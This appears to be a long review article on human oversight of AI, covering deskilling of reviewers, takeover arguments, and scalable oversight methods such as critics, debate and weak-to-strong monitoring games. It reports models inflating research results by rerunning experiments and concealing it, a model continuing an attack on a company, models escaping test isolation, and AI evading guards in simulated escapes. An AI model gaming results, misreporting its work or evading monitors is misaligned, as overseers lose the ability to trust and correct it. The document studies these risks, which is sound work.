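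In the three months before AI arrived, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Something other than deskilling may have caused the fall. The clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long they searched. She also thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after statistical adjustment. When the doctors used AI in the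 second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. That difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or a change in patients or workload lowered detection with and without AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

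| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, but a moderate loss is still possible. The experienced doctors' true rate in the last phase could have been as low as about 23%, a fall of roughly 5 points.

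The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. During the period when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on some days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably come to rely on the software without losing the underlying skill. The Norwegian team also describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held up, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a search of the medical literature that found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

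### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The more work people hand to agents, the less often they look for evidence or weigh alternatives themselves, and they need those habits to supervise the agents well.

They add that poor supervision could make later models harder to supervise. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they judge agents partly by how users respond. Suppose a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then rewards smooth plans, whether or not they are good, and overseers approve those plans with even less thought. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this feedback loop "potential", and the evidence for its steps varies:

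| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People become less careful as approvals accumulate | Measured within a session; suggestive over months |
| Using AI weakens the skill needed to judge its work | Measured, with conflicting results |
| Developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate models | Common practice, but nobody knows how many of the approvals are careless |
| Training favours output that is easy to approve | Inferred, partly from models' tendency to flatter users |
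| Such output makes overseers less careful still | Inferred, partly from users' greater trust in models that flatter them |

The first two rows come from different people doing different jobs, and no study followed the same overseers through all five steps. Developers could also break the loop by checking approvals against independent evidence, such as whether the approved code later failed.

A common objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve. The company reviewers who became stricter after agents arrived are evidence that people do adapt, at least professionals whose employers expect them to review code.

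### Where will future checkers come from?

Most people who check AI's work today learned their trade by doing that work themselves. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automated plants were also monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

Junior staff learn from routine work. A lawyer who has drafted hundreds of contracts can notice a missing clause, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the question of when someone who only reviews AI drafts would lose that ability. A newcomer might never acquire it. A firm that lets AI do the drafting saves on junior salaries immediately, while the shortage of experienced lawyers comes later and affects the whole profession.

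Suppose a profession has 1,000 people who can check senior work. Training takes ten years and each person then works for another 25, so 40 people retire and 40 qualify every year. If firms halve their intake of juniors today, there will still be 1,000 checkers in ten years. After that the number falls by 20 a year, and hiring more juniors then takes another ten years to help.

Some evidence suggests this risk is real. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, most developers said that code review now felt less like mentoring. The mammography study also suggests that a profession with fewer experienced people would catch fewer of an AI's mistakes. On the other hand, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did no worse without AI after using it, but they had carried out every examination themselves, with software pointing things out. A junior gets no such practice when AI does the whole task. Chen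 and Stratton found no significant fall in total employment at firms that adopted agents, but a firm can keep the same number of staff while hiring fewer beginners.

### Which remedies work?

**Practice without AI** is the most direct answer to deskilling. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't possible. The World Economic Forum article compares this to pilots who must regularly fly without autopilot. It is unclear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI after they began using it, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

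**Rotation and breaks** are meant to keep reviewers fresh. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' changes, but they didn't test this. The results from Anthropic suggest that rotation would help little on its own. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so about five in six would still get through if rotation kept everyone that fresh. Rotation could also move reviewers away from the code they know best.

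Forming a judgement first did not improve doctors' scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and it made the AI more likely to repeat the doctors' diagnoses. The researchers had asked the AI to analyse each case independently, even when it had already received the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An analysis that repeats the overseer's view adds little, so overseers should record their view where the AI can't read it.

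The evidence for **warnings** is better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. These doctors scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations, but they received both aids together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light averaged ratings from three AI models, so it would be less useful for errors that those models also miss.

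**Rules written in advance** spare people from repeated approval requests, but they blocked 25 percentage points less of AI agents' overreach than case-by-case approval did in the initial sample of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. Users presumably found it hard to foresee what an agent might try.

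**Planted errors** can show whether an overseer is still paying attention, which approval records alone can't. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that organisations hide known mistakes in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. Bainbridge had warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Slightly less trust may be good with AI agents, but reviewers would spend some of their limited time on fake problems.

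## The argument that unchecked output could lead to catastrophe

So far, the damage from overloaded reviewers and slow reactions has been limited. Knight Capital's faulty program cost one company $460 million, and trading went on the next day. Some researchers argue that the same weaknesses could lead to a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of people's control over their future. Their argument has five premises:

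1. AI systems do a growing share of consequential work.
2. People check a shrinking part of that work.
3. Copies of a model share errors or aims, so faults in the unchecked part don't cancel out.
4. Competition punishes those who slow down.
5. Nobody can undo some of the resulting harm.

These five premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because they don't address how large the harm would be. A leaked customer database does permanent harm but isn't a catastrophe, so someone could accept all five premises and still doubt that any unchecked fault would cause one. The argument has a fast version and a slow version, which give different explanations of how the harm could grow that large.

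### Do the premises hold?

AI's share of the work is growing quickly at the companies that make it. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research. Claude also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part of it, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%. The company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Most other organisations probably rely on AI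 much less.

It is harder to tell whether people are checking a shrinking share of the work. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers kept reading the extra code that agents wrote and sent more of it back. But some agents now do far more work than people could read. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screened every action before it took effect, more than a billion in all, and blocked about one in 47,000. Screening a billion actions at ten seconds each would take more than 17,000 people a month of full-time work, so software must have done nearly all of it. Eleven people could review the roughly 21,000 blocked actions in a month, at five minutes each. People therefore see very little of what these agents do, though software screens the rest, and the remaining risk depends on what that software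 misses.

Shared errors make the worst case worse. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 copies will make one each day, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If all the copies instead share a flaw that causes a mistake on one day in a hundred, there will be no mistakes on most days and 10,000 on the others. The average is 100 a day in both cases, but a society that can cope with 100 serious mistakes every day might not cope with 10,000 in one.

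Real models are somewhere in between. When Anthropic reran the model that had broken into a company and then stopped, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, but not all. Models from different companies can also share bad habits. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, describes how an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model inflated their research results with the same trick. There is less evidence that models share aims. Anthropic worries that misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers didn't intend, could build up as models design their successors. The Decoder quotes the company's warning about a possible future in which rare cases might end up "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

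Competition puts pressure on developers. A firm may profit from skipping checks when others bear most of the damage, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes this view to Anthropic, which says it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Two months later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt common limits and not cross one until it has become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

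Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also notes that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep making its models more capable while staying under the limit. The exchange suggests that rival companies can discuss slowing down but still have an incentive to continue.

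Some harm is irreversible. If thieves copy a model's weights, for example, nobody can get the copies back. But most AI mistakes can be undone, such as a bad change to a website, which a programmer can reverse in minutes.

### The fast version: AI research that people can't follow

The version of the argument in which catastrophe comes quickly depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "not inevitable" but says it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. If each model builds a better successor more quickly than the last, a flaw in one could affect all the later ones before anyone finds it.

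*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a detailed scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. By late 2027, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies of a model that thinks about 50 times as fast as a person, so each copy does about a year of thinking every week. The staff can no longer follow the research, and then find signs that the model is misaligned. In one ending, the company carries on because it fears losing to China, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, it slows down, switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.

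For a while, events moved more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an 11-week study of Anthropic. Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. This directly affects oversight, because during the 11 weeks METR spent on its study, Anthropic would have made as much progress as it previously made in about 22 weeks.

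The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI researchers with the best people in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

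They reached the first of these forecasts by several routes:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the levels of automation that Anthropic reported | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |

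The dates are fairly close, but the methods aren't independent, since they draw on overlapping evidence about Anthropic. The forecasts have also moved a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, even his version of the model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues haven't settled on why the model was wrong, and warn that they published in a hurry and may have made errors.

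METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Readers can't assess the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic says it removed details that could help other developers speed up.

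Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic about how close the danger is. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models at the time posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results, but found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk to be low, this time for the company's models as of mid-July, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

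Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and it also covers many sceptics.

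### The slow version: people lose influence without a disaster

In the slow version, people could gradually lose influence without any AI escaping or deceiving anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People also exert influence deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but these methods work better when the same people could strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI can do people's jobs more cheaply, they lose that leverage.

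A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if most of the money came from a few companies that run AI systems, much as rulers with oil revenue have less need to listen to taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence in one area would spread to others. Companies with more money can buy more political influence, and politicians set the rules under which companies make money. AI may also produce much of what voters read and watch. At each step, people who hand a job to AI get it done better or more cheaply, so those who refuse fall behind.

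Better checking would do little to prevent this, because people could go on losing influence even if every tax assessment, news article and court document that an AI system produced were correct. The slow version could therefore happen without shared errors, but it does require that AI take over more of the work, that competition keep people from opting out, and that people end up without the power to reverse their loss of influence.

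Kulveit and colleagues support this with historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, but they can't say how fast it would happen. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they don't work but still vote, own property and have considerable political influence in many countries. But governments have to keep the trust of workers who expect pensions of their own, and it isn't clear what would happen if nearly everyone stopped working. Employment at the firms Chen and Stratton studied shows little sign of the process so far.

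### Experiments take time, and knowledge is scattered

In late 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee objected to takeover scenarios in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, arguing that thinking faster doesn't remove the need for trial and error. A chess program can look ahead because the rules are simple and fixed. But Thomas Edison had to test 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb, because nobody could have found it by reasoning alone. Physical trials are slow, and they need help from people who will want to know what they are helping with.

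The second objection is that knowledge matters as much as speed and doesn't transfer well between fields. Knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, and much of what rocket engineers know is in their heads or in private databases. Lee therefore expected many AI systems with different strengths, none of them able to take over. He also suspected that on many tasks AI would level off near the limits of human knowledge.

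Bostrom replied to Lee that a more intelligent system could choose designs that need less trial and error, like Lego bricks that fit together without measuring. Events since then have gone against some of Lee's expectations. The strongest models are generalists, and AI has proved theorems that no person had proved. But mathematics doesn't test Lee's point about physical experiments, because it doesn't need such experiments.

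AI research is an intermediate case. Its experiments run on computers, but they take time and use scarce chips, so faster thinking doesn't speed up everything. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. That guess fits two very different futures:

- If some fixed share of the work can't go any faster, that share must be 37.5%. Progress could then never exceed about 2.7 times its original pace, however fast the researchers became.
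- If every fivefold increase in researchers' speed doubles progress again, researchers who work 100 times as fast would make progress about seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This makes an early limit less likely, but it can't rule out a later one. Even if AI research did accelerate without limit, factories, clinical trials and armies would still operate in the physical world. The fast version of the argument therefore also requires the AI to gain power there, by persuading people to help or by controlling machines.

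### Control without reading everything

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI underlying both versions of the argument. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. On this view, hospitals, courts and banks will adopt AI only as fast as law, habit and caution allow, however quickly the models improve. That would give people time to find and correct failures.

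Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control a system without inspecting everything it does. Operators can restrict what it can access, build in fail-safes, monitor it and audit it. Engineers already use such methods with software they don't trust, and the methods don't require anyone to be cleverer than the system. They add that competition can reward caution. Uber and Cruise gave up on driverless taxis after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo expanded.

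Their later writing narrows the disagreement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean small or predictable. Later that year they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the scenario's authors. Both sides agreed that if AI soon became able to do everything human experts can, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems. They mainly disagree about whether such AI is close.

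One reply is that slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection if the dangerous step happens inside an AI company, which can use its own systems without waiting for others to adopt them. Claude went from leading about 1% of Anthropic's research to leading 26% within months, and the change didn't need approval from institutions such as hospital boards or courts.

Limits on access can also fail, as they did when models in isolated tests reached the real internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that those failures call for better engineering. Their methods are less useful against gradual disempowerment, because no single action in it would trigger a fail-safe. For example, if a minister signs a national budget that an AI system drafted, without having time to understand it, the AI has in effect decided how to spend the money. To prevent this kind of loss, Narayanan and Kapoor rely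 on adoption being slow enough for voters and lawmakers to respond.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

The fast version of this scenario can't happen until AI can do original research. Owen and Bye report an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

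On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but evidently still found its idea difficult to carry out. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method, which it didn't acknowledge, but it fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

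The test also supports the worry about checking, because it shows that an AI system too weak to replace researchers can still give them a lot of unreliable work to check. When Sol and Fable 5 made little progress, both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. According to their internal records, both recognized that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Epoch AI's researchers then had to check every result themselves.

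The test is compatible with METR's finding that AI is speeding up research, because AI can help people work faster long before it can work alone. METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking this possibility. The test also covered only one invention, and models are improving quickly. Hong and colleagues recall that AI failed every task when Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026. In the group's broader October round, the best models met most of the requirements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. For now, people have to choose the ideas and judge the results, and the fast version becomes much more plausible if they no longer need to.

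## Using AI to check AI

Software does nearly all the screening of what Anthropic's agents do, and AI companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at most of the skills a task needs. Most of these methods use AI to help people make judgements with less effort or better information, so people also need to know when they can trust that AI.

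### Testing oversight without a superhuman judge

To test a way of checking an AI system's answers, you have to know which answers are right, which is a problem if the system is better than everyone who could mark its work. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (November 2022) proposed a way around this. Researchers choose tasks that specialists can do but that non-specialists and the AI model both fail at when working alone. They let the non-specialists work with the model, then use the specialists' knowledge to mark the results. The non-specialists stand in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do.

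The first experiment used the simplest possible method, a chat with an unreliable AI assistant. Participants used it to answer exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts they had too little time to read properly. They did substantially better than the assistant did alone, and better than they had done without it.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises work on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The 2022 design also needs specialists who are more reliable than the model, and such specialists are getting harder to find. When GPT-6 Astra disagreed with physicists' own solutions to research calculations, the physicists were sometimes wrong.

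### Shlegeris's view: people could check, but can't afford to

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on actions that people can't understand. He thinks the more important case is an AI system that takes many actions, any one of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it.

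Suppose a company has 2,000 hours to review a million AI actions, or about seven seconds for each. If it takes three hours to find out whether a code change hides a security weakness, the company has time to check only 666 changes. When review time is limited, a method of oversight is useful if it gives the same quality of judgement for less human time.

Shlegeris calls the resulting verdicts labels, and developers can use them both to block bad actions and to train the model. There may be too few labels (a throughput problem), or they may arrive too late (a latency problem). An agent does nothing useful while it waits for a verdict, and training a model on its own recent actions works less well when the labels are late. Shlegeris also asks how many labels powerful models will need. If a developer could train a model on a thousand labels instead of a million, the same 2,000 hours would allow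 two hours for each.

Shlegeris concedes that some actions could be so subtle that checking just one would use up a project's whole budget, which would make them effectively impossible to check. He expects that the first dangerous models won't be much cleverer than people, so he thinks this case matters less in practice.

Another gap in his account is that an action can be harmless by itself but harmful as part of a plan. One commenter asked what it would mean to understand a single left turn by a maze-solving AI without understanding its route. Another replied that a reviewer can read the full record of an agent's work on a pull request, but then each check again takes more effort. The account also says little about labels that are easy to produce in large numbers but share the same errors, which is a particular danger when AI produces them.

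### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a model that reads another model's work and describes what is wrong with it. A reviewer might have to read all 400 lines of a change to a program to decide whether it is safe. If a critic reports that a loop skips the last customer on a list, she can check that claim by reading just a few lines.

OpenAI uses a critic on every pull request in its internal code. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. The critic did much better when it could read the whole codebase than when it saw only the changed lines. She also gives a rule for when a comment is worth making:

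expected damage avoided > cost of checking the comment + expected damage if the comment is wrong

An AI critic can find more faults by flagging more code. Suppose a code change contains ten faults. A critic that flags everything suspicious might make 50 comments and find nine of the faults, but the developer would also get 41 false alarms. A critic that flags only the most likely faults might make five comments, get four right, and miss six faults. OpenAI trained its critic to make a larger share of its comments correct.

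The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that developers liked the comments. Trębacz says she several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour's work that it was right. Developers could also believe a comment that was wrong, and they can't react to a fault the critic never mentioned. Trębacz adds that some developers had started to treat the critic's approval as a guarantee that code was safe to release. AI review also hadn't made it easier for the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues to keep up with their reviews.

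### When two checkers share blind spots

OpenAI's critic and the AI that writes much of the code are both parts of the same model, Codex. A second check helps most when it catches mistakes the first one misses, but two parts of one model may well miss the same mistakes.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, they miss 10% together, and the second checker has achieved nothing. For cases in between,

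chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of faults that each checker misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* at 10% and *r* at only 0.3, the two checkers together miss 3.7% of faults, nearly four times as many as independent checkers would.

Running more copies doesn't solve this. Suppose every copy of a model misses the same 5% of faults, and each copy also misses about one in 19 of the rest at random. One copy misses 10% in total, two copies together miss about 5.3%, and a hundred copies still miss 5%.

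The mistakes a model leaves in its own code are more likely to be ones it can't recognise. If a company plants ordinary human mistakes in some code and its critic catches nine in ten, the critic could still do much worse on code written by the same model. Models also tend to rate their own output above better human work. A critic from another company should help, though models from different companies share some weaknesses. Trębacz also mentions the risk that a coding model could learn to write code with problems its reviewer doesn't catch.

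### Splitting a job into checkable parts

Someone who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" contains three claims: that she was born in Warsaw, that she won two Nobel Prizes, and that both were in physics. A reader can look up each one and find that the third is false, because her second prize was in chemistry.

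Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an AI to fact-check sentences. It divides each sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each claim, picks out quotations, explains what they imply, and rates the claims and the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common rating. They measured the AI's confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed with this rating.

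The AI judged 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the AI was right about 87.7% of them. People recruited online, with no particular training in fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The experiment did not compare this AI, which split sentences into parts, with one that judged whole sentences, so it doesn't show how much the splitting contributed.

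Splitting work into parts to check works badly when a fault lies in how the parts fit together. Two components of a program may each be safe but leak private data when connected. Claude's agents could divide Fermat's Last Theorem into thousands of smaller statements because a proof checker confirmed that the pieces fit together, but most work has no such check. Errors also accumulate. If someone judges each of 20 parts correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is 36%.

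### Help that made people worse at checking

Jain and colleagues found that the AI was the better fact-checker overall, but people did better on the 280 sentences where at most 62% of its runs agreed. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but dividing the work this way also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs.

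They then tried to help people with the difficult sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 and gave each group different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how five of the groups did when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
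| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Two analyses arguing opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Only quoted evidence had a statistically significant benefit. It raised accuracy on the difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3% without steering raters towards a conclusion.

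In a further round, the researchers combined the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences with majority votes from people who saw the evidence, and reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people who had taken part before could join this round. The last round supports this explanation, because by then raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were working alone. A company that tested an assistant on new staff could therefore find a year later that it was making them less accurate.

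The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much people's errors overlapped with the AI's. If the errors had been independent, an unaided rater and the AI would both have been wrong on about 13% of the difficult sentences. With complete overlap, both would have been wrong on about 33%. The actual figure was about 15%, so people were a fairly independent check on the AI, even though they were weaker fact-checkers.

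Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes the better rater in almost all cases. AI may still have odd weaknesses that people don't share, and it has to learn from people what people want. An AI rater might also deliberately sabotage its ratings, and institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than dishonest software.

### Debate between two models

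In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether an 80-page contract allows her to keep a dog. One model quotes a clause that bans pets, and the other quotes a later amendment that allows dogs under ten kilograms. The judge has to compare two passages instead of reading 80 pages. Researchers hope that a false answer will be harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

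The raters in the table who saw two opposing analyses were in effect judging a very short debate, with one statement from each side and no replies. They did no better than unaided raters and significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence. Jain and colleagues note that in earlier studies debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Their raters could search the web themselves, so they may have had little to gain from the debate. A longer debate, in which each side could attack the other's evidence, might have turned out differently.

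Debate can also fail in ways that a better judge wouldn't prevent. A dishonest debater could give an argument with so many steps that its opponent can't find the false one. The two models could cooperate to deceive the judge, or one answer could be easier to argue for, whether or not it is true.

### How oversight changes as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They had models play games in which one side, the "Houdini", tries to get round the oversight of the other side, the "Guard". From the results they gave each model a rating in each role. As in chess, the ratings predict who will win:

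chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The researchers then compared these ratings with a general measure of ability, based on which models' answers people prefer in blind comparisons. From this, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the original Guard on that measure. In an ordinary contest, a competitor with a 400-point lead wins about ten times in eleven.

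| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of the players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to useless, even though it looks much the best result, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. It is encouraging that better judges did better in Debate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the Guard.

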